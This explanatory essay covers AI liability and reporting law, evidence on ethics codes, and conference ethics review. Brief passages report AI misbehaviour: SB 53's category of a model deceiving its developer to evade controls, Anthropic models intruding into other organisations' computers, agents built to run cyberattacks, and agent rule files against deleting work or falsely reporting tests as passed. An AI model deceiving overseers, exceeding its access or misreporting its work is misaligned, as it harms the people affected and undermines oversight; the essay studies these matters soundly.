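The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of both intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. It defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. The user need not have bad intentions. For example, a company that sells software for shortlisting applicants should expect some managers to use the scores to choose whom to dismiss.

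Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and assess any new risks the data reveal. This is sensible, because no first list of risks is complete. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but lawmakers have delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

Scientific research is largely exempt, and the exemption has three limits that a research group could easily miss:

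1. A system is exempt if people developed it and put it into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. A university that also uses its experimental screening tool to hire staff loses the exemption.
2. Research, testing and development of other systems are exempt until the system goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore experiment in its laboratory, but has to comply by the time it sells the result.
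3. The exemption for work before marketing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Running the tool on old, anonymous applications is laboratory work, but trying it on people who are applying for jobs is not.

The Act also exempts models published under an open-source licence, but not high-risk systems, banned practices or uses that require a notice to the public. So a team that releases an open model for letters may have no duties under the Act, while a company that turns it into a tool for screening tenants or applicants would have to check its own duties.

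Under the preamble to the AI Act, all research should also follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". Lawmakers left much of the early work on AI to ethics codes, but these often don't make clear what to do about unforeseen harm, as JSAI's and ACM's codes show. The Act's research exemption applies only to the Act itself, so researchers who injure someone through carelessness can still be sued for negligence.

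### Duties that need no foresight

Reporting laws avoid the argument about foreseeability. A developer has to report an incident whether or not anyone could have expected it.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
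| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of digital products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 |

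The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more companies than the others. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), it applies to products ranging from baby monitors to computer programs. Manufacturers must also file a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

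These laws still depend on foresight in one respect, because legislators had to define an incident in advance. SB 53 lists four kinds: death or injury resulting from theft of a model or tampering with it, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, would probably not have qualified as an incident. Judging by the public accounts, the intrusions by Anthropic's models into other organisations' computers would not have qualified either.

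The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took seven months to find the fourth intrusion, and a 15-day limit would have started only then. A developer that never searches its records may never trigger a deadline, so reporting duties work best when developers must also search for incidents.

### One injury under three rules

In January 2027 a company starts selling a household assistant app in Finland and Germany. It has tested the app on 5,000 questions, including several hundred about cleaning. In March a man asks how to unblock a drain and happens to mention his pet bird. The app tells him to combine two cleaning products, and the gas injures his lungs. His medical costs and lost wages come to €80,000. Two years later researchers discover the cause, a previously unknown side effect of an ordinary-looking data set.

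**Under negligence**, the man would probably lose. Dangerous cleaning advice is a foreseeable kind of harm, but the company tested for it, and no reasonable tester would have thought to include a bird. This rule rewards care and lets a small company or a university try new things without risking bankruptcy over something it could not have prevented. But it leaves the man to bear the loss, though he did nothing to deserve it. To win, he would have to show which further test a careful company would have run, even though the company holds all the records.

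Under strict liability, the company pays if the claimant can show that its app was defective. An assistant that tells people to make poisonous gas is clearly less safe than they are entitled to expect. The company's best reply is that the app's advice is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. The comparison is weak, because the app's software composed the advice itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. No court has settled the point under the new directive.

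The strongest argument for strict liability is that the company can spread the loss. If five of its million customers suffer such an injury each year, compensation costs €400,000, or 40 cents per customer. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to estimate *p* itself. A careless developer facing a negligence claim can hope that no court will work out the true risk, but a developer that pays for every injury saves money whenever it finds a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The argument against it is that a risk of unknown size is hard to insure, and some useful products may never reach the market. It also makes a careful company pay for this injury just as a reckless one would.

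**The development-risk defence** is unavailable in Finland, so a Finnish victim gets his €80,000. In Germany, if the country has adopted the new rules, the result depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is the side effect of the training data, nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of 2027, and the company wins. If the defect is the dangerous answer, anyone could have discovered it by typing the right question, so the defence fails.

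A German case from 1995 favours the victim. A bottle of mineral water had exploded and injured a child, and the producer argued that no technique could reliably detect every hairline crack. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence because the industry already knew that cracked bottles could explode. AI developers likewise know that models contain hidden faults, even if they can't find each one. A company could answer that the bottle was one defective item among sound ones, whereas every copy of its app has the same fault, which makes it a design fault. It could also object that the defence would hardly ever apply to AI if a single unlikely question were enough to make a fault "discoverable".

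Supporters of the defence think that making companies pay for undiscoverable faults discourages innovation and prevents no accidents, since nobody can guard against a danger unknown to science. That is a fair point about deterrence, but someone still has to pay the hospital bill. For a product on sale to a million people, Finland's rule seems better, because the company can cover the loss by raising its price by 40 cents, while the injured man would have to bear it alone. The case for protection from liability is stronger for a university group that gives its model away, and the directive already exempts most such groups.

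The defence is also temporary. Once researchers publish the side effect in 2029, the company has to correct the app if it still controls it. If it fails to do so and another bird owner asks about a drain in 2030, the company will have no development-risk defence in either country.

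## Does reading or having a code change what people decide?

Breaking an ethics code rarely brings a penalty as serious as a lawsuit, so a code has to work mainly by changing what people decide when nobody is forcing them. Experimenters have tested this by giving people a code and recording their choices, and business researchers have compared organisations with and without codes. The results are less discouraging than some writers on AI ethics believe, but they give little evidence that a code works by itself.

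### An experiment with 168 developers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested ACM's code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The students earned extra credit on a course project, and a survey company recruited the professionals, who had at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, told them that ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that strong ethical standards were the backbone.

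Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The scenarios covered matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. McNamara and colleagues based seven of them on posts about ethics from a question-and-answer site for programmers and took the other four from Cleek and Leonard (1998), an earlier experiment with business students that they were replicating. They had first tried asking people about dilemmas they had faced at work, but concluded that developers might not remember any or might not want to discuss them.

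The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked the students' clicks to see who looked at the code. The result for students was the same after excluding two who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the company's description.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official emissions test. Of the professionals who had seen the ethics code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who hadn't seen it. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

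After the questionnaire, participants could say whether any scenario had reminded them of a news story. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen, and none of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with a notorious case may influence developers more than a code does.

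That idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experiment's other evidence because nobody assigned students at random to know about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways from those who don't. Students also mentioned the scandal only after answering, when anyone who had just agreed to write cheating software had a good reason not to bring it up. Only one professional mentioned it, so the professionals' answers can't show whether the idea is right.

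### What the experiment could have missed

With so few participants, the experiment could detect only a very large effect. Suppose half of the professionals without the code would choose a given answer. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.098

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 27 percentage points for the professionals and 35 for the students. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 scenarios, which makes detection harder. If the code had changed the mind of one professional in ten, the experiment would have missed the effect on a given scenario at least five times out of six. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 390 people in each group.

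The largest gap among professionals is weak evidence that codes work. It came on a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same answer. With 11 scenarios, at least one gap that unlikely would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, and students showed almost no gap on the same question (45% and 47%).

The comparison group may also have made any effect harder to see. Those participants had read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared ACM's code with a short reminder to be ethical. If such reminders have some effect, the code may have worked too, but no better than the reminder. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) describes a 1979 experiment in which 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks. Students who had received a letter from the company president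 supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter didn't mention ethics.

Participants said what they would do, but they might act differently with an angry customer on the phone. That difference could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of the code. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the small sample and the artificial choice between two actions.

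The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about unforeseen harm, because none of its scenarios was about AI and each told the participant what the problem was. A team whose chatbot has an unknown fault must first suspect that something might be wrong. The experiment tested only whether a code changes what people decide when they already face a clear dilemma. It did not test whether a code might lead a team to run ten extra tests, which is possible even if the code has no effect on clear dilemmas.

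### How "no evidence" became "no effect"

McNamara and colleagues found "no evidence" that ACM's code influences ethical decisions, but warned that a larger sample might give a different result. Later writers were less careful. Hagendorff (2019) wrote in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that the study's main finding was that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. The experiment could not have shown either, because it was too small to rule out a useful effect and nobody observed the professionals' behaviour.

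*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) cites the same experiment to claim that ACM's code had no impact on "work practices". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) misquotes the experiment's conclusion, changing the opening words "Despite its stated goal" to "Despite our stated objective". "Its" refers to ACM's code, but the misquotation reads as if the researchers had set out to prove that the code worked and had failed. Gogoll and colleagues quote the finding accurately, including the important words "when compared with a control group".

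McNamara and colleagues slightly encouraged the stronger reading by asking in their abstract what could improve decisions "if not a code of ethics". Hagendorff also has other reasons for doubting AI guidelines. He argues that they lack enforcement, that companies use them to discourage binding laws, and that commercial pressure leaves developers little room to raise concerns. Those arguments could be right even if reading a code has a modest effect.

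### What 79 studies of business codes found

Companies have had codes of conduct for much longer than AI researchers have. Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies of whether company codes work, and the results were mixed.

| Result | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| The code was effective | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
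| The code could be counterproductive | One study |

Counting studies in this way gives a survey of two hotels the same weight as one of several hundred companies, so the table can't show whether codes usually work. The results differ partly because researchers meant different things by "effective", such as less fraud, a better reputation or a more diverse workforce, and partly because they used very different methods.

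Studies of students tended to report more negative results than studies of managers and employees. Kaptein and Schwartz attribute this to experiments in which students receive a code and make a decision immediately, which is a crude model of how codes influence people. Cleek and Leonard's experiment, which was one of these, found no significant effect from the code or from changes to its design. McNamara and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. Doctors and engineers may absorb their profession's standards over many years, and a short reading can't reproduce that.

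Opinion surveys had the opposite bias. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code, but their satisfaction does not show that the code improved anyone's behaviour. Of the 79 studies, 61% relied on people's perceptions of practice, and only a handful used harder evidence such as legal actions against companies.

In one of the very few studies that followed an organisation over time, Kaptein and a colleague measured the effects of a new code at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam. Six months after the code was introduced, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. Vehicle damage is a real outcome, but the study had no similar airport without a new code for comparison, so better drivers or better weather might explain the fall. Kaptein was also a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so he had a professional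 interest in the result.

Another experiment, from 1982, is closer to what a junior researcher might face. Participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a profit forecast and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Some were told that the company's code protected employees who told a more senior manager the truth, and others that the code did not cover such a case. The two groups' decisions differed by only three percentage points. The researchers concluded that codes were not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment showed only that a boss has more influence than a code. That distinction may not matter much to a PhD student whose supervisor is in a hurry to release a model.

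### Professional codes and company codes

All of this research concerned company codes, whereas the ACM and JSAI codes come from professional societies. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (Somers, 2001) compared the two kinds in a survey of 613 management accountants in the United States. Accountants whose companies had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work, but professional codes had no such association. Accountants were no more likely to report wrongdoing they had seen under either kind of code.

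The difference is unsurprising, because an employer can train people, check their work and dismiss them, while a professional society mostly waits for complaints. But Somers also found that companies with codes put more emphasis on responsibility to society, as well as on profit, so they might have had less wrongdoing even without a code. Accountants are not AI researchers, but their profession takes its codes at least as seriously as computing does, so the result is discouraging for learned societies.

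The finding on reporting is especially worrying when harm is unforeseen. ACM's code relies on members to report signs of risk. If codes do not make people more willing to report wrongdoing they have seen, they may do even less when someone has only a vague suspicion about a model.

### Having a code and enforcing it

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that single studies miss. Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about having a code. Schell-Busey's dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), which drew on more than 30 years of research, found no detectable effect from the mere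 existence of a code, but fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one. Critics of AI principles usually repeat the second conclusion.

Both papers conclude that enforcement helps, but *Good apples in good barrels* notes that this finding rests on a limited number of studies.

Schell-Busey recommends relying mainly on persuasion and keeping sanctions for cases that need a stronger deterrent, much as NeurIPS does in its ethics review.

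*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) provides the most detailed evidence on what accompanies a successful code. Kaptein surveyed 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees and asked how often they had seen 15 kinds of misconduct in the past year, such as misleading customers. He then tested how much of the variation in their answers he could explain as he added more information. A working-paper version, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), gives the figures for each step.

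| Information in the model | Variation in observed misconduct explained |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, workplace and rank only | 0.5% |
| Adding whether the organisation has a code | 2.4% |
| Adding how often it communicates the code | 5.1% |
| Adding how well it communicates the code | 16.0% |
| Adding how many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| Adding how managers put the code into practice | 30.9% |

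Allowing for combinations of these factors raised the figure slightly, and the published version gives 32% for the full model. Whether an organisation has a code is therefore a very poor guide to how much misconduct its employees see, and its managers' behaviour is a much better one.

These figures depend on the order in which Kaptein entered the variables. The number of issues in the code seems to add only 1.7 points, but it added 10.5 when entered straight after the existence of a code. Good content, clear communication and good managers tend to occur together, so the model can't cleanly separate their effects.

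In the model with all six kinds of information, having a code was associated with slightly more observed misconduct. This result is hard to interpret because the model holds constant how well an organisation communicates its code, and an organisation without a code has no score for that. It would therefore be rash to conclude that codes do harm.

### Why these correlations do not prove cause

Imagine 200 companies, half with good managers and half with bad ones. Good managers like codes, so 80 of their 100 companies have one, compared with 20 of the 100 badly managed ones. Employees see serious misconduct in 10% of the well-managed companies and 40% of the badly managed ones, and having a code makes no difference in either group.

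| | Companies with a code | Companies without a code |
|---|---|---|
| Good managers | 80, of which 8 have misconduct | 20, of which 2 have misconduct |
| Bad managers | 20, of which 8 have misconduct | 80, of which 32 have misconduct |
| All | 16% have misconduct | 34% have misconduct |

A researcher who compared only the figures in the bottom row would think that codes halved misconduct, even though the codes had no effect. Statistical controls can correct this error if the researcher measures the quality of management, but surveys measure it badly.

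To measure how well managers put the code into practice, Kaptein asked employees in his survey whether their managers were good role models and would never authorise unethical conduct. An employee who had watched her manager lie to a customer would answer no, and would also report having seen misconduct. The two answers are correlated partly because they describe the same event. His finding that managers matter most is plausible, but the survey probably exaggerates how much more they matter.

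Misconduct can also lead a company to adopt a code. Kaptein and Schwartz note that companies often write one when they face legal action, which would make codes look useless or harmful. A code may also teach employees to recognise misconduct they used to ignore, and they would then report seeing more of it even if behaviour improved.

McNamara and colleagues' small experiment remains valuable because random assignment avoids most of these problems. It isolated the effect of the code, which business surveys can't do even with thousands of participants in real jobs. But it had too few participants, and the jobs in it were imaginary.

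### Recent evidence from AI developers

Studies of people who work with AI have found a similar pattern. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 25 product managers, who oversee what a software team builds and when it launches, and a survey of 303 people in similar roles. All used generative AI at work. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles for responsible AI.

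The product managers could take some steps without anyone's backing, such as reviewing their own work and protecting private data. They needed the organisation's support to run audits, have people attack a system to find weaknesses, or delay a launch. These costly measures are also the most likely to reveal a fault nobody expected. A code addressed only to individuals would therefore include requirements they couldn't meet alone. But the survey relied on self-reports, and it has the same causal problem as the research on business codes, since responsible companies probably do more of everything on the list.

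In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines for using AI responsibly in software work, based on answers from 860 Microsoft developers. A year later, they showed the guidelines to 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. On average, 89% wanted to adopt them in their own work. The researchers warn that developers may endorse guidelines they would not keep following. Only 8.3% of the developers invited at Microsoft responded, so those who did may have been more interested in the subject than most.

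Some developers now write rules of conduct for AI agents. An agent that writes software often works from an instruction file stored with the project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two AI models to find statements that matched Australia's national AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Such statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

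Many of the rules behind this figure are ordinary good engineering, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Typical rules require the agent to keep passwords out of the code, get approval before deleting anything, and not call work finished when a test has failed. About 21% of the files had rules on accountability, while only 0.6% had rules on the wellbeing of people, society or the environment. Gao and colleagues read 93 files closely for fairness and found none that mentioned discrimination or bias. Most of the fairness rules were about translation and access for disabled users.

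The rules also mainly protect the people closest to the work, whereas ACM's code puts the public first. In the samples the researchers read, 57% named developers, project maintainers or other contributors, and only 20% named the software's users or society. Several rules seem to come from bad experiences. One project blocks a command that discards work because it had "caused work loss multiple times". Developers who have lost work will write such a rule without a code of ethics, but they may never learn about harm to strangers.

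Of the 95 files read for accountability, 57 required human approval before an action and 15 required a check of the result. This difference matters for unexpected behaviour because approval can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it won't reveal that the finished program gives dangerous advice. Technical settings and scripts, which can block an action, made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements. The rest relied on the agent to follow written instructions.

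Nobody has tested whether agents follow these rules. A fairly easy test would be to run the same job hundreds of times with and without a rule and compare the results. The experiment with teams of agents building a sepsis program gives some reason for doubt, because telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Even a clear result about AI agents would not settle whether codes influence the people who build them.

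### What a decisive experiment would look like

A cheap first step would be to repeat McNamara and colleagues' experiment with scenarios about AI, about 400 people in each group, and a comparison group that reads nothing about ethics. Another group could read a short account of a real scandal instead of a code. This would properly test whether knowing about a scandal changes what people decide, as the responses of students who remembered the Volkswagen case suggested.

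A better experiment would observe real work. Suppose 400 teams of developers each spend a week turning a language model into a chatbot for a public library. The organisers have hidden a fault in the model, so that it tells anyone who mentions a wheelchair that the building has no lift. The chatbots never go online, so nobody gets hurt. The organisers assign the teams at random to four groups of 100:

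1. The first group gets a guide to programming style of the same length as ACM's code.
2. The second gets the code.
3. The third gets the code and learns that an inspector will examine its tests and can withhold part of its payment.
4. The fourth gets the style guide and the same inspector, but no code.

The organisers then record whether each team tests the chatbot with disabled visitors, finds the fault, reports it and refuses to launch. Scorers should not know which group a team is in. Without the fourth group, nobody could tell whether the third did well because of the code or because of the inspector.

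With 100 teams per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between two groups. That is still a large effect. Detecting a 10-point difference would take almost four times as many teams. University courses could supply some of the teams, although students might behave differently from professionals.

A week is also too short to show whether a code changes a profession's habits. Kaptein and Schwartz recommend measuring several companies before and after they introduce a code. A large AI company could improve on this by introducing its code in different offices in random order over two years, so that a scandal or a change of management would not determine which office got it first. Outside auditors would have to test samples of each office's systems, because a rise in reported problems at the offices with the code might mean either that staff had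 become more careless or that they had started looking for problems.

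## Do conference ethics rules change the research?

Business codes seem to work better when someone enforces them. AI conferences can enforce their rules in a way most learned societies can't, because researchers need publications and organisers can refuse a paper until its authors deal with an ethical problem.

Such a rule could affect three things. Suppose the team behind the tenants' letter-writing model submits a paper about it. The rule may get the team to *disclose* whether it has considered possible harms, perhaps by ticking a box. It may change the paper's *wording*, for example if the team adds a warning that nobody has tested the model as a chatbot. Or it may change the team's *conduct*, so that somebody tests the model with parents before release. A warning is useful if the housing charity reads it, but only new tests would have revealed the fault.

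### From submission to ethics flag to decision

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced impact statements and let reviewers attach an *ethics flag*, a formal mark that a paper raises an ethical concern (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). The organisers sent the 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Flagged papers with weak technical reviews did not go to the advisers. NeurIPS would have rejected most of them anyway, but their authors could then submit them elsewhere with the ethical concern unresolved.

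In 2021, the year of the switch to a checklist, the NeurIPS ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection, as Nishi and colleagues recount. Most large conferences now follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Authors submit a paper with a completed checklist or an ethics statement.
2. Several reviewers read it, and any of them can flag it.
3. Ethics reviewers or programme chairs examine the flagged papers. Authors can answer the criticism and promise changes while reviewers can still raise their scores.
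4. The programme chairs accept the paper, accept it on conditions, or reject it.

Ethics reviewers usually only advise. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed 20 people who publish at the four leading conferences on computer security, including several who had chaired them. Three of the four have an ethics committee. One or two committee members read each flagged paper and question its authors, but the programme chairs decide. Occasionally a conference publishes a controversial paper with a note of concern on its first page. The networking conference SIGCOMM did this in 2015 with a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. Some interviewees doubted that such notes help, because copies on public preprint servers often lack them.

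Many ethics flags concern simple omissions. At FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers, most often because a study of human subjects didn't mention an ethics committee. The authors cleared up some of these cases by replying.

In 2026 NeurIPS asks authors whether their research conforms to its ethics code "in every respect" and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They can answer "no" to the second question if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" and explains that it briefly mentions a benefit and no harms. *ARA* (2026), about using AI to check whether research can be reproduced, answers "yes" and points to a discussion of what such tools might do to peer review.

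Security conferences require more. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX also requires authors to identify everyone the work affects, weigh harms against benefits, and describe precautions or list any remaining risks. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that this analysis gets a page of its own. Two smaller conferences, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, but all six main security conferences can reject a paper that doesn't comply.

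### What authors disclose

Three audits have counted how many authors discuss ethics. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covered music research. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covered security. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) covered language technology.

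| Conference | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 (music), 133 papers | Optional extra page on ethics | 28% used it |
| Four leading security conferences in 2024, 1,154 papers | Discuss ethics where relevant | 27% did |
| NIME 2024 and 2025 (new musical instruments), 50 papers on AI | Compulsory ethics statement | 98% had one |
| EMNLP 2025 (language technology), 1,809 main-track papers | Compulsory question on whether the paper discusses risks | 47% answered "yes" |

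These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some papers have little to disclose. Many of the security papers that didn't discuss ethics contained proofs or system designs. Of the 116 security papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest.

Most NIME authors wrote a single paragraph on the subjects its guidelines mention (funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare) and little else, so NIME's high figure is less impressive than it looks. Fewer authors used ISMIR's optional page, but 29 of the 37 who did discussed possible harms. Thirteen of them mentioned copyright infringement and only three mentioned the climate. The average statement had 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

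Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 had an ethics statement, and only two mentioned that a model might infringe copyright. One team had copied about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was legal. Authors who expect criticism may understandably use an ethics statement to defend their work, but that does little to help anyone the work might harm.

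### Half the authors "dismissed" risks, or did they?

EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted papers for 2025, and the authors apparently knew in advance that it would. Jinnath and Zhao used an AI model to extract 73,922 answers from the checklists and checked a sample by hand. The answers came from 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in a second track called Findings. Jinnath and Zhao give the number of papers as 3,124 in one place, but 3,214 is correct because each checklist has 23 questions and 3,214 × 23 = 73,922.

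Their most striking result is that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" is probably too strong, because Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 "no" answers to the question on risks, about 12% of the papers, so most of the 53% must have chosen "not applicable". A team that studies the grammar of medieval Icelandic may be right to choose that, but it is also the quickest answer to give, and the checklist requires no explanation.

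Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. Across all questions in the main track, 44.9% of these explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. Word count is a crude measure, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, since "we release no data" can be a good reason. Leaving the space blank is harder to defend, and authors who answered "no" on risks did so in 17.1% of cases, compared with 3.1% for a question about their own use of AI assistants.

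Some authors also wrongly answered "yes" on risks, citing a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), the answers were contradictory. For instance, authors said they had not used or created any data or software, then said they had documented it. The paper's abstract gives 6% for such contradictions, but its detailed counts support the higher figure.

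### Rejecting papers that have no ethics section

In 2025, USENIX Security tested a much tougher rule that required every paper to discuss ethics in a separate section and gave authors an extra page for it. The guidelines are explicitly not exhaustive, and authors don't have to follow them exactly but must have thought about ethics. In principle, this is a sensible way to cover risks the guidelines don't list.

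The rule caught many authors by surprise. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of the year's two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. Slides from the security workshop CSET quote the chairs' totals for breaches of all the submission rules as 245 papers in the first round and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 for the year. If the two sources are counting the same rejections, the rate fell from over 20% in the first round to about 9% or less in the second, evidently because authors learned to include the section.

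The interviews suggest that the quality of these sections varies widely. More than half of the 20 researchers said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, but two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A former chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Another pointed out that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their paper, which is a good reason to make the section compulsory even if many people fill it with platitudes.

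Disclosing a danger is also much easier than reducing it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks to test security. In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the system, but they reported a concrete measure against misuse in only 15%. In 91%, by contrast, they described how they had kept the agent from damaging their own laboratory or its surroundings. Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules, so repeating the audit in 2028 could show whether compulsory analysis narrows the gap.

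### What authors change after a flag

In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues published the first serious attempt to find out whether a rule changed the work, which counting statements can't show. They followed flagged papers after ICLR had rejected them. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

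Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, with their 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The flags for 2021 were not public. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn, so the team searched for later public versions. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract and list of authors, so the team ranked possible matches by several kinds of similarity and then read 601 pairs by hand. They judged that 446 of the pairs were the same project.

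Four researchers then located each ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and sorted the papers into five groups.

| What changed between the versions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

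A new paragraph on limitations or possible harms counted as a change in wording. "Procedures" covered matters such as consent, oversight and data access, and "methods" covered the data, models and experiments. By this standard, 76 of the 446 papers (17%) showed a change in conduct. These changes included removing identifying information, adding safety tests and obtaining approval from an ethics committee.

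To see why the figure was so low, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions were missing from the next version. The authors' incentives explain this well. A reviewer who likes the reply can raise the paper's score before the decision but has no further say after a rejection, and the reviewers at the next conference may never notice the problem.

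In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who hadn't raised the concern gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who receive such reviews have more to gain from satisfying the technical critics.

Three authors agreed to an interview. One said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several criticisms as fair, cut the part reviewers had focused on, and recruited 5,000 people to label more data. That author still thought the main objection was about presentation. The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

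### How much of the 17% is due to the flag?

Some of the 76 teams would have changed their methods without an ethics flag, because researchers revise papers between conferences. Nishi and colleagues can't tell how many, because they had no comparison group of similar unflagged papers. If 12% of unflagged papers on the same subjects also added a safety test or a consent procedure by their next version, the flags would account for only about 5 percentage points.

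ICLR's organisers could get a better estimate from their own records. Some reviewers flag papers readily and others almost never do, so the organisers could compare papers that happened to get a strict reviewer with similar papers that didn't. This would be close to assigning flags at random.

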